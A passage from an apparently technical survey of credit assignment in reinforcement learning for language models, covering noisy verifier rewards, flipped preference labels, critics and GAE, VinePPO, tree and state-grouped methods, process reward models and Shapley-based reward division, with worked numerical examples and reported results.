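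GRPO would cancel the correction. For verdicts of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the corrected rewards are 1.29, −0.14, −0.14 and −0.14. GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.73 and −0.58, the same as without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the other responses, as RLOO does, and divide by a fixed or slowly changing scale instead of the group's standard deviation.

Their second method, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, FN. It gives each accepted response a weight of FN and each rejected response a weight of FN − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Correct answers then get an average weight of zero and wrong ones get −0.7, so the model learns by moving away from wrong answers. This is the ordinary REINFORCE update with a fixed baseline of 0.8, so the choice of 0.8 can affect training only through gradient noise, clipping and the KL penalty.

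With artificial errors at these rates, both corrections generally beat uncorrected training and came close to training with correct rewards. Cai and colleagues also tested the forward correction on the errors a rule-based checker makes naturally. They estimated the false-negative rate by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, in per cent.

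| Model | Rule-based checker | With rejections overturned | With forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker, but it also changes how GRPO scales its advantages. Finding out how much of the gain comes from knowing the error rate would require an uncorrected run with the same scaling. Using a small language model to overturn individual rejections helped only one of the four models, possibly because the small model also approved some wrong answers.

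Misjudging the error rates mostly changes the size of the step. Suppose the true rates are 0.1 and 0.2, but the designer believes they are 0.2 and 0.3. The backward correction then gives correct answers an average reward of 1.2 and wrong ones −0.2. The gap is 1.4 instead of 1, so the steps are 40% too large. If the designer believes the rates are 0 and 0.1, the gap is 0.78 and the steps are 22% too small. The direction stays right as long as the estimated J is positive. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the backward correction did well when the estimates were too low and worse when they were too high. The forward correction was much less sensitive, as we would expect if the estimate only sets a baseline.

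### Flipped preferences

Human preferences have no correct answer to check them against, so the nearest measure of error is how often people disagree. The labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

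If every comparison had a right answer and each person independently got it wrong with probability ε, two people would agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 73% would then mean an error rate of about 16%, and 63% would mean about 25%. These error rates are probably too high, because some pairs of answers are nearly equal in quality and some disagreements reflect real differences in taste.

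The Bradley-Terry model gives the worse of two similar answers a fairly high chance of winning, but it doesn't account for a person who clicks the wrong button on an easy pair. If a share ε of the choices flips at random, the better answer wins with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)P instead of P. The factor 1 − 2ε is J again, but here it multiplies the probability of winning, and the reward model has to convert the resulting probability back into a difference in scores.

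The conversion compresses large differences more than small ones. With ε at 16%, a reward model that fits the flipped choices for a single pair would change the difference as follows:

| True difference in score | Fitted difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.62 |

The fitted difference never exceeds 1.66, however large the true difference is. The better answer still gets the higher score, but a serious mistake counts only about 2.5 times as much as a slight flaw, when it should count five times as much. The reward model also can't fit every pair this way at once. If A scores 1.6 above B and B scores 1.6 above C, A must score 3.2 above C, which exceeds the 1.66 limit caused by the flipped choices.

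In DPO, flipped choices affect the policy directly. Suppose the policy correctly favours one answer by three points. As in reward-model training, a correct label then produces an update of 0.05, while a flipped label produces one of 0.95, which is 20 times as large and in the opposite direction. Most pairs get only one label, so a large enough policy can also memorise the flipped ones. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found that raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points could lower a model's win rate by 30 percentage points.

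### Robust preference losses

One simple remedy is to treat every label as only probably right. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded choice and L′ the loss for the opposite choice. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, minimizes

(1 − ε)L + εL′.

With ε at 10%, this loss is lowest when the policy favours the recorded answer by 2.2 points. Above that margin, the loss pulls the policy back, which keeps it from becoming overconfident about any single label. But the minimum still differs from the one clean labels would give, because the loss assumes some labels are flipped but doesn't remove their effect.

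Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead:

[(1 − ε)L − εL′]/(1 − 2ε).

With ε at 10%, the weights are 1.125 and −0.125. Cai's backward correction would give the same values to an acceptance and a rejection if both error rates were 10%. Averaged over random flips, the loss equals the loss for clean labels. In the three-point lead example, a flipped label now has about six times the effect of a correct one, down from 20 times.

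The robust loss requires an estimate of the error rate ε, and like the backward correction, it removes the bias without adding information. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall that is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. At an error rate of 16%, reaching the same bound as with error-free comparisons therefore takes about 2.2 times as many comparisons.

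### Error rates that depend on the response

All of these corrections assume one error rate for every response, but people make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. Suppose labellers choose the worse answer in 5% of easy pairs and 40% of difficult ones, and the correction assumes an average rate of 20%. After correction, the average signal is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times its true size for easy pairs and 0.2/0.6 = 0.33 times its true size for difficult pairs. Training still favours the better answer in both cases, but easy pairs count 4.5 times as much as difficult ones.

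Cai and colleagues tested a verifier that rejected correct answers more often in some formats than in others. It rejected 5% of correct answers in a standard format and 45% of those in a riskier one, such as a decimal. It also accepted 20% of wrong answers in any format. J was therefore 0.75 for standard formats and 0.35 for riskier ones. Training without correction lowered the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2%, and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

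The fall is surprising because both values of J are positive. The verifier always gave the same verdict to the same response, so sampling that response again couldn't average out the errors. The size of the recovery is hard to explain by the error rates alone. The forward correction only changes the baseline and the scaling, and neither gives the model information about which formats the verifier misjudges. Most of the gain probably came from changing how GRPO scales its advantages, so the experiment doesn't show that these corrections can repair errors that depend on the response.

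## Estimating how good an unfinished response is

Even an accurate reward for a whole response doesn't show which steps led to it. One way to find out is to estimate the chance of success at each point and see where it changes.

### Credit as a change in expected reward

The value of an unfinished response is the average final reward the current policy would receive by continuing from that point. A step's credit is the value after the step minus the value before it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem. Its first step leaves the chance at 50%, its second contains a mistake that lowers the chance to 10%, and its third ends in a wrong answer.

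| Point in the response | Value | Credit for the step just taken |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | |
| After step one | 0.5 | 0 |
| After step two | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| After step three (final reward) | 0 | −0.1 |

The credits add up to −0.5, which is the final reward minus the expected reward at the start. The sum always equals this difference because each value in between is added once and subtracted once. Response-level credit with a baseline of 0.5 would give each of the three steps −0.5.

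Both kinds of credit produce the same update on average. For the tokens of step two, the part of the surprise that came from step one acts as a baseline, because it doesn't depend on them. The part that came from step three averages zero whatever the tokens were, because the value after step two is already an average over everything that can follow. Only the −0.4 depends on step two, and response-level credit adds the other two parts as noise.

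With exact values, the squared credits of all the steps in a response add up, on average, to the variance of the final reward. If the chance of success is 50%, that variance is 0.25. In a 100-step response, the average squared credit is then 0.0025, compared with 0.25 for every step under response-level credit. If the steps' eligibilities are similar in size, exact values would cut the variance of the whole update roughly a hundredfold, which is a best case because values have to be estimated in practice.

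Because values depend on the current policy, even exact ones would still penalize a better method that the model can't yet carry through.

### Critics and generalised advantage estimation

PPO gets its values from its critic and turns them into advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) set out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

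δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Here V(s_t) is the critic's prediction before step t, and r_t is any reward that arrives right after the step. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards and is usually 1 for language models. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the later surprises each step receives. If the critic predicts the values in the example correctly, the advantages are as follows:

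| λ | Step one | Step two | Step three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.225 | −0.45 | −0.1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

With λ = 0, each step gets only the change in the critic's prediction. This signal has little noise but depends entirely on the critic. Suppose the critic fails to detect the mistake and predicts 0.4 after step two. Step two then gets −0.1 and step three gets −0.4, so the wrong step gets most of the penalty. If the critic always fails to detect this kind of mistake, more data won't help.

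With λ = 1, each step is credited with the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before it. The critic then supplies only a baseline, so its errors can't bias the average update, but each step's credit includes the noise from all later steps. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise because it can make an algorithm settle on a poor solution even with unlimited data. They still found that a λ below 1 worked best for their simulated walking robots, where the critic was accurate enough that the reduced noise outweighed the added bias.

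With language models, by contrast, relying less on the critic seems to work better. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tried values of λ from 0.95 to 1 and found 1 best, in line with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that PPO did worse the more it relied on its critic. Even λ = 0.95 relies heavily on the critic in a long response, because a token 100 tokens before the end receives only 0.6% of the last surprise directly and must get the rest of its information from the critic. But with λ = 1, the critic only gives each token a better baseline, so PPO no longer measures what each token contributed.

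### How well critics rank steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested the critic. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a collection of high school competition problems. At each reasoning step, they let the policy finish the response 256 times and took the share of correct answers as the true value. They counted the critic's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that share. The critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%.

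Kazemnejad and colleagues then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so close to 20% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. Its errors also grew as the response went on. They suspect that the critic memorises early steps, which resemble its training data, and fails to generalise to the more varied later ones.

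This critic was well trained, judging by the usual check. Its explained variance, the share of the variation in true values that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks. The two results are compatible because much of the variation may be between problems, while credit for a step depends entirely on differences within a problem. Suppose the model solves half the problems 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and that values within a problem vary with a standard deviation of 0.15. A critic that only recognised the problem would have an explained variance of 0.8 but couldn't rank two next steps at all.

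A critic this poor may explain why response-level credit has done so well against PPO.

### Sampling fresh continuations

A language model can restart from any point in a response if we feed it the text so far. VinePPO uses this to replace the critic. For each step of each training response, it does the following:

1. It feeds the model the problem and the response up to the start of the step.
2. It samples nine continuations and takes the share that reach the right answer as the value.
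3. It does the same for the end of the step and subtracts the first value from the second.
4. It gives the difference to every token in the step.

The policy doesn't train on the continuations, which are used only to estimate values. In one example, the model had to find g(4), given that f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. In its second step, it set out to calculate f(4) when it should have looked for the x that makes f(x) equal to 4. That step got −0.6. The later steps led to a wrong answer but got zero, because the response no longer had a chance of being correct.

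Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B and the smaller RhoMath 1.1B on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy in all four combinations, ahead of PPO, RLOO and GRPO, and its lead was wider on the harder MATH problems. It also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy. VinePPO kept all of PPO's settings and changed only the value estimates, so the comparison between these two is a clean test of better credit. The costs on MATH were as follows:

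| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, seconds per training step | 80 | 312 |
| VinePPO, seconds per training step | 380 | 583 |
| Saving in training steps to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Saving in time | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

The larger model's figures are consistent with each other. For the smaller model, taking a ninth as many steps, each 4.75 times as long, should cut the total time by a factor of about 1.9, not 3.0, unless the early steps were much faster than average.

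The comparison with RLOO and GRPO is harder to interpret, because every method trained on 64 responses per question but VinePPO also generated continuations. For a response of ten steps, nine continuations from each starting point add up to about 50 full responses. RLOO and GRPO would also have had less noise with 50 times as many responses, but they would have had to train on all of them, which takes far more compute than generating them. VinePPO's continuations need no backward pass, which is why they less than doubled the time per training step for the larger model.

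### What nine continuations can detect

Sampled values are also noisy. If the true value is 0.5, the share of successes among nine continuations has a standard error of √(0.25/9), or 0.17. A credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is 0.24. If a step lowers the chance of success by 0.05, the effect is too small to detect with nine continuations. Reducing the standard error of the credit to 0.05 would take 200 continuations at each point.

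Another of Kazemnejad and colleagues' examples probably contains such noise. The model had to write (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as a single fraction, and two consecutive routine steps got credits of −0.3 and +0.4, though neither contained a mistake or an insight. These credits would fit 8 successes out of nine before the first step, 5 between the two steps and 9 after the second. If the true chance of success had stayed at 8 in 9, five or fewer successes would come up about 1% of the time, which is often enough to be expected in a batch with thousands of steps. One unlucky estimate distorts two credits in opposite directions, because the end of one step is the start of the next.

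VinePPO's estimates used nine samples each, and 70–90% of them were within 0.05 of the true value. This accuracy seems surprising, because at a true value of 0.5 the nearest possible estimates, 4/9 and 5/9, both miss by 0.056. Most of the accurate estimates must therefore come from points where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Such points seem to be common, since most steps in these responses had little or no effect on the chance of success.

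They also help to explain why a few continuations are enough for training. The errors average zero, so the average update is right even with one continuation per point. When the chance of success is 50%, credit estimated this way would have a variance of 0.5, twice the average squared credit of 0.25 under response-level credit. At a 95% chance of success, the variance would be only 0.095, while the average squared response-level credit would still be 0.25 if the baseline stayed at 0.5. On RhoMath, accuracy rose as Kazemnejad and colleagues went from one continuation to three and then nine, and the extra sampling saved at least as much training time as it took.

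Restarting the model also introduces error. While generating, a model stores intermediate results for the text so far. Feeding it the same text again recomputes them, and tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured this effect at close token choices in three models. The test replaced one token, continued the response and compared the outcomes. Even two identical replays from the stored results disagreed on 9–23% of the eligible credit estimates. Feeding the text in again changed the estimate 14–28 percentage points more often. Matteson concludes that a single replay is unreliable at such tokens under any method. The effect on an average over nine random continuations is probably smaller, because ordinary sampling already adds much more variation than rounding does.

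### Segments and trees

VinePPO places its steps at line breaks and punctuation, which may not be where the value changes. When the model is almost certain to write a token, the value before that token already accounts for it, so the token gets a credit near zero. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore ends a segment after a fixed number of low-probability tokens. It estimates each segment's credit from sampled continuations and optionally applies that credit to only the low-probability tokens rather than the whole segment. On GSM8K, this method was 6–12 percentage points more accurate than PPO and GRPO.

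For longer responses, they arranged the samples in a tree. Suppose a model writes four versions of the first third of a response, continues each in four ways, and continues each of those in four ways. It produces 64 complete responses from 84 segments, which is as much text as 28 separate responses. The value of each branching point is the average reward of the responses below it. On 500 MATH problems, the tree version beat GRPO by 7–11 points when responses had a limit of 2,000 or 4,000 tokens. Limits this tight favour a model that reaches its answer sooner, so part of the gain may come from shorter responses.

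Several other methods build trees on purpose. *TreeRL* (2025) reports that tree search produces more diverse and effective responses than independent sampling with the same amount of generation. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) branches only between an agent's complete steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a third method, TreePO, which also avoids processing shared text repeatedly.

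Tran, Yao and Yu (2026), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, sample responses independently, as GRPO does, and look for beginnings that happen to match. Take the earlier group of four answers, in which the correct one shares its second sentence with one failure, while the other two failures share a different sentence. The values and credits are:

| Point | Value | Credit |
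|---|---|---|
| Before the second sentence | 0.25 | |
| After the sentence that leads to one success | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| After the sentence that leads to none | 0 | −0.25 |
| End of the correct answer | 1 | +0.5 |
| End of the failure that shared its sentence | 0 | −0.5 |
| End of the other two failures | 0 | 0 |

These values take no extra computation, but responses soon stop sharing text. Once a response shares its text with no other, its value equals its own reward, so the change in value is zero at every later step. The method, called TEMPO, therefore adds the changes in value to GRPO's advantage rather than using them alone. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it reached higher accuracy than GRPO and PPO on mathematical and medical questions in a similar training time.

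### Steps taken from the same state

Agents return to the same situation more often than written responses do. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, several attempts at a task may all find the agent in front of the same closed fridge. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), or GiGPO, collects the actions taken from such a repeated state and compares their results. This is the kind of overlap that Jia and colleagues' theorem relies on and that ordinary text lacks. As *State2State* (2026) sets out the formula, the advantage of an action is

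A = A_E + ωA_S,

where A_E compares the whole attempt with the other attempts, A_S compares the action with the others taken from the same state, and ω sets the weight of the second part. GiGPO needs no critic and no additional attempts. Its reported improvements over GRPO are more than 12% on ALFWorld and more than 9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out that attempts in the same state can still have made different progress. Suppose ten attempts reach a hall with a locked door. In five, the agent already has the key and goes to the door, and four of these succeed. In the other five, the agent searches a drawer for the key, and two succeed. The group's average success rate is 60%, so going to the door gets +0.2 and searching the drawer gets −0.2, although searching is the right choice for an agent without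 the key.

This error does less harm than it seems, because in a large group the average is only a baseline. An agent that went to the door without the key would fail and get −0.6, so the update still favours searching the drawer over going to the door. The error does add noise, and clipping can keep the errors from cancelling exactly. But −0.2 would be badly wrong as a measure of what searching the drawer achieved. HGPO reduces the problem by also comparing attempts whose recent histories match.

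### When a comparison identifies a step's effect

Zhang gives conditions under which a comparison measures a step's effect. We first specify an alternative to the step, since the effect may depend on which alternative we choose. We then restore two copies of the exact state before the step. For an agent, this state includes files, databases and web sessions as well as the text. We run the recorded step from one copy and the alternative from the other, and let both continue under the same policy, time limit and verifier. If we do this for many steps drawn from the population of interest, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect.

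Without a restored state, a text log may not reveal even the sign of the credit, as in Zhang's example of an action that always matched a hidden condition. Suppose the hidden condition is which of two versions of a website the agent sees. The agent always used the search box on version A and the menu on version B, and it always succeeded. The log fits both of the following worlds:

| Version | Recorded choice | Its reward | Reward for the other choice, world 1 | Reward for the other choice, world 2 |
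|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Search box | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Menu | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, the search box works on both versions and the menu works on only one, so the search box is better by 0.5 on average. In world 2, the menu works on both and the search box is worse by 0.5 on average. Restoring version A and trying the menu would immediately show which world is real.

Training on the model's own responses avoids the problem as long as the credit calculation uses all of the recorded text, because the policy's choices depend only on that text and chance. The problem can still arise with logs of people at work, or with a state summary that leaves out the key.

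### Whether the comparisons used equal resources

Most of these methods report gains over response-level credit, but at different prices:

| Method | Tasks | Reported result | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | MATH, GSM8K | Best accuracy with both models | Nine continuations per step |
| Segment policy optimization | GSM8K | 6–12 points above GRPO and PPO | Continuations for each segment |
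| Segment policy optimization, tree version | MATH | 7–11 points above GRPO | Fewer than separate continuations would need |
| TEMPO | Mathematics, medicine | Above GRPO and PPO | Comparable training time |
| GiGPO | ALFWorld, WebShop | Over 12% and over 9% above GRPO | No critic or extra attempts |

We can't rank the methods from these figures, since the models, tasks and settings differ. Zhang checked how 42 papers on credit assignment for language models reported their comparisons. Forty included a baseline matched in the number of attempts or responses, and 39 tested the credit method separately from the rest of the system. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget, and another 21 partly matched them. Only ten repeated the training to measure how much the results varied, and 21 reported no uncertainty. The 42 papers weren't a random sample, so these shares may not hold for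 the whole field.

The most important missing comparison is between assigning credit more finely and generating more responses with the same total computation. Zhang found no systematic study of this, and conjectures that generating more responses is the better use of computation on short problems, while finer credit is better on long ones.

### Runs of many turns

The need for finer credit grows with the number of decisions that share a verdict. Zhang gives these typical ranges:

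| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Household and shopping simulations | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

By the earlier calculation, using exact values could reduce the variance of an update about threefold for three steps and a hundredfold for 100 turns. Zhang warns against assuming that the noise always scales with the number of turns, since it also depends on the baseline and on how the eligibilities vary together. As evidence of the problem, the survey cites RAGEN, a study in which agents trained on a single verdict per run ended up repeating the same safe actions.

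Sampled values are hardest to obtain in long runs, where they would help most. Sampling nine continuations from every turn of a 100-turn run is equivalent to generating about 450 full runs. Each continuation also needs a restored copy of the environment, which can take seconds to minutes to set up, and a live website may be impossible to restore.

Many methods for agents therefore return to learned critics but make the prediction task easier. Turn-PPO treats each turn as one action, so the critic predicts a value once per turn instead of once per token. With λ = 0.95, a turn 50 turns before the end still receives 8% of the last surprise directly, whereas a token tens of thousands of tokens before the end would receive almost none. AgentPRM trains its critic partly on the critic's own prediction one step later, and its reported sample efficiency is eight times that of labelling steps by continuations.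 SWEET-RL gives the reference answer to the critic during training, but never to the agent. CARL updates only the decisions about which the policy was most uncertain. It matched full training with 72% fewer updates, although an uncertain decision isn't necessarily an important one.

In a conversation with tools, a change in value can also come from luck. Suppose an agent with a 50% chance of success calls a tool that works nine times in ten. If the tool works, the agent's chance rises to 55%, and if it fails, the chance drops to 5%. The call's average credit is zero, since 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, but in a single run it gets +0.05 or −0.45. A written solution doesn't have this noise, because only the model's tokens change the text. Even perfect values would leave the noise in an agent's credit unless the critic also predicted the value between the call and the tool's reply.

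## Scoring the steps and dividing the reward within a response

Estimating credit from sampled continuations requires a lot of generation and an environment that the learner can return to an earlier state. The alternative is to give each part of a response its own reward. People or a trained model can score the parts, or a formula can divide the score of the whole response among them. This usually takes less computation during training, but the policy may learn something other than what the original reward was meant to encourage.

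### People who mark spans and steps

In ordinary RLHF, a person picks the better of two answers without saying why. In 2023, Zeqiu Wu and colleagues instead asked people to mark the faulty spans in long answers and name the fault, such as a false statement or an irrelevant sentence. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault and gave the policy most of the scores at the phrase or sentence they concerned. Missing information has no location in the text, so the score for completeness came at the end. This feedback also makes the reward less ambiguous, because if an annotator marks the name "Jacob Zuma" as false, we know that the other answer didn't win merely because it was longer.

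For mathematics, the natural unit to score is the reasoning step. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school word problems. Both methods produced similar shares of correct answers, but models trained only on final answers more often reached correct answers through faulty steps. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human judgments of single steps. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of these judgments are wrong.

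### Process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) learns from such labels to score the steps of new responses. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained one on PRM800K and used it to choose among 1,024 answers to each problem in the MATH collection. The chosen answer was correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt. The step scores therefore contain information about correctness, at least when the policy isn't being trained to raise them.

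Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd, another PRM, learned from sampled continuations. VinePPO also samples continuations, but Math-Shepherd does so in advance, and the PRM then scores new responses without further sampling. However, the labels reflect whether the sampling model can succeed after a step, not whether the step is valid. Suppose a step counts as good if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. A wrong step from which the model recovers one time in five is then labeled good 83% of the time.

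PRMs also differ in what they predict. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, point out that Skywork's PRM estimates the probability of success at each step, while Qwen's looks for the first error. Skywork's is close to a critic, except that a critic keeps learning from the current policy's results, while a PRM usually stays fixed. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a fixed PRM loses accuracy as training proceeds.

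### Token rewards inside a preference-trained model

A model trained by DPO already contains a reward for every token. Apart from a constant, the score that DPO reads off the policy, β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], splits into a sum over the tokens, with

reward for token y_t = β ln[π(y_t)/π_ref(y_t)].

If π is exactly the best policy for the RLHF objective, this has a familiar meaning. Working out the probability of a single token under that policy gives

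β ln[π(y_t)/π_ref(y_t)] = V(after the token) − V(before it),

where V is β times the logarithm of the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's continuations. The token reward is therefore a change in value, for a slightly different kind of value. Take the earlier response in which the chance of success went from 0.5 to 0.5, then 0.1, then 0. If these are the reference model's chances and β is 1, the three steps get 0, −0.46 and −0.16, close to the ordinary credits of 0, −0.4 and −0.1.

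A trained model only approximates the best policy. Its loss also depends only on the total for each response, so an error that moves credit from one token to the next within a response doesn't raise the loss. RTO, a method by Han Zhong and colleagues, uses these token rewards for RLHF. PRIME, a method for mathematics and code by Ganqu Cui and colleagues, learns similar rewards from verdicts on final answers. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a seven-billion-parameter PRIME model averaged 48.9% on five mathematics tests. Their own training with verifier rewards alone reached 48.3% from the same base model, so the token rewards had at most a small advantage there.

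### Dividing one score

Another way to get token rewards is to divide the reward model's score among the tokens. ABC, a method that Alex Chan and colleagues published in 2024, does this using the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each token when it computes the score. If the score is 2 and a token has 30% of the attention, that token gets a reward of 0.6. This takes almost no extra computation because the reward model has already computed the weights. But Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) caution in *S2T-RLHF* that attention may not reflect what caused the score, since a reward model can attend to a word that has no effect on the score.

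The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, measures a part's contribution as the average amount by which adding it raises the score, over every possible order of adding the parts one at a time.

Suppose a three-step solution sets up an equation, solves it and checks the result. The full solution scores 0.9. It scores 0.6 without the check, and zero if either of the other two steps is missing. The table shows how much each step adds.

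| Order of adding the steps | Set up | Solve | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up, solve, check | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Set up, check, solve | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Solve, set up, check | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Solve, check, set up | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Check, set up, solve | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Check, solve, set up | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The shares add up to 0.9. Simpler rules do worse here. Using only the written order gives the first step nothing, although the solution is worthless without it. Removing one step at a time gives shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 2.1 and so count the same success more than once.

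The number of possible subsets to score grows from eight for three steps to more than a million for 20, so practical methods must sample or group the parts. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) trains models that make recommendations, and divides credit among segments using the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value. The Owen value uses only orders of adding parts in which members of the same group stay together. With 12 parts in three groups of four, it requires 32 comparisons for each part, while the full Shapley value requires 2,048.

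Both versions also require scoring text with pieces missing. A reward model trained on complete answers may score such fragments badly, and those errors carry over into how the reward is divided.

### What a division leaves unchanged

Extra rewards are safest with potential-based shaping, where each one is the change in a function Φ of the text so far, and Φ is zero at the end of every response. The changes in one response add up to −Φ(start), which is the same for every response to that prompt, so the extra rewards can't change how those responses rank. If each step is credited with its own reward and all later ones, the extra rewards add −Φ(before the step) to its total. This term is a baseline, so even a badly chosen Φ leaves the average update unchanged.

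Dividing a score so that the shares add up to the original total provides a weaker guarantee. *SCAR* (2025) rewards each part of a response with its Shapley value as soon as the part is complete, and includes a theorem that the best policy stays the same. But an individual update can still move the policy in the wrong direction, because an earlier part's share depends on the parts that come later.

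Suppose an opening sentence scores 0.2 by itself, and the policy can follow it with X or Y. X is meaningless alone but raises the response's score to 0.9. Y scores 0.6 alone and raises the response's score to 0.7.

| Second sentence | Total score | Share of the opening | Share of the second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

X makes the better response. But if the second sentence gets only its own share of the reward, training favours Y, because much of the credit for X goes to the opening. SCAR can combine the Shapley rewards with part of the original reward at the end of the response. In this example, training then favours X as long as the Shapley rewards have less than half the weight.

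Adding up PRM scores changes the objective. If every step scores 0.9, a five-step solution earns 4.5, and ten harmless extra steps raise this to 13.5. Multiplying the scores penalizes the extra steps, because the product falls from 0.59 to 0.21. Taking the lowest score gives 0.9 in both cases, but extra steps can't raise it, so the policy has a reason to write as little as possible.

### Comparisons with response-level training

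In *SSVPO*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply Shapley values to reasoning steps by inserting them in different orders to form alternative solutions. On seven benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, SSVPO did better than RLOO, GRPO, VinePPO, segment policy optimization and other methods, with gains of up to 11.6% in accuracy and up to 18.1% fewer tokens. Part of the reduction in tokens comes from identifying steps with zero credit, which the model can learn to omit.

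S2T-RLHF is one of the few methods tested on human preference data. It replaces each sentence with variants, measures how the reward model's score changes, and uses those changes to divide the score among the sentences. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. Chen and colleagues argue that sentences are a better unit than tokens because people judge claims and tone, not isolated words, and because splitting a noisy judgment too finely amplifies its errors. In the formulas the shares add up to the original score, but the implementation clips them for stability, so they add up only approximately.

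They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. GPT-4o-mini and a separate reward model compared its answers with those of models trained in other ways. The remaining percentages are ties.

| S2T-RLHF compared with | GPT-4o-mini, wins–losses | Reward model, wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| Response-level RLHF | 53.0–36.5 | 51.1–39.5 |
| ABC | 51.5–38.0 | 48.7–43.8 |
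| SCAR | 48.1–43.1 | 45.8–44.1 |
| Sentence shares only | 54.5–35.4 | 49.5–44.6 |
| Token shares only | 48.6–41.6 | 52.2–43.5 |

The lead over response-level credit is clear, but the 1.7-point lead over SCAR could be chance, since it would take about 12,000 comparisons to distinguish a gap that small from chance. The last two rows only partly support the argument for sentences, because token shares were a stronger competitor than sentence shares when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Better evidence for sentences is that token-only training became unstable more easily at high learning rates. No people judged the final answers, so any of these methods could have benefited from a trick that language models rate highly.

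*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different ambiguity, about which tokens each of several rewards depends on. A model that writes SQL queries may get separate rewards for following the required format, producing a query that runs, and returning the right result. If the query uses "at least 30" where it should use "more than 30", the model misses only the last reward. Response-level credit also spreads that penalty over the format tags, which were correct.

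Their method, MRTPO, finds the relevant tokens as follows:

1. It adds the information behind every reward to the prompt, such as the format rule, any error message and the reference query.
2. It feeds the finished response through the model again and records the predicted probabilities at each token.
3. It repeats this with the information for one reward left out.
4. It measures how much the two sets of predictions differ at each token, and calls this difference q.
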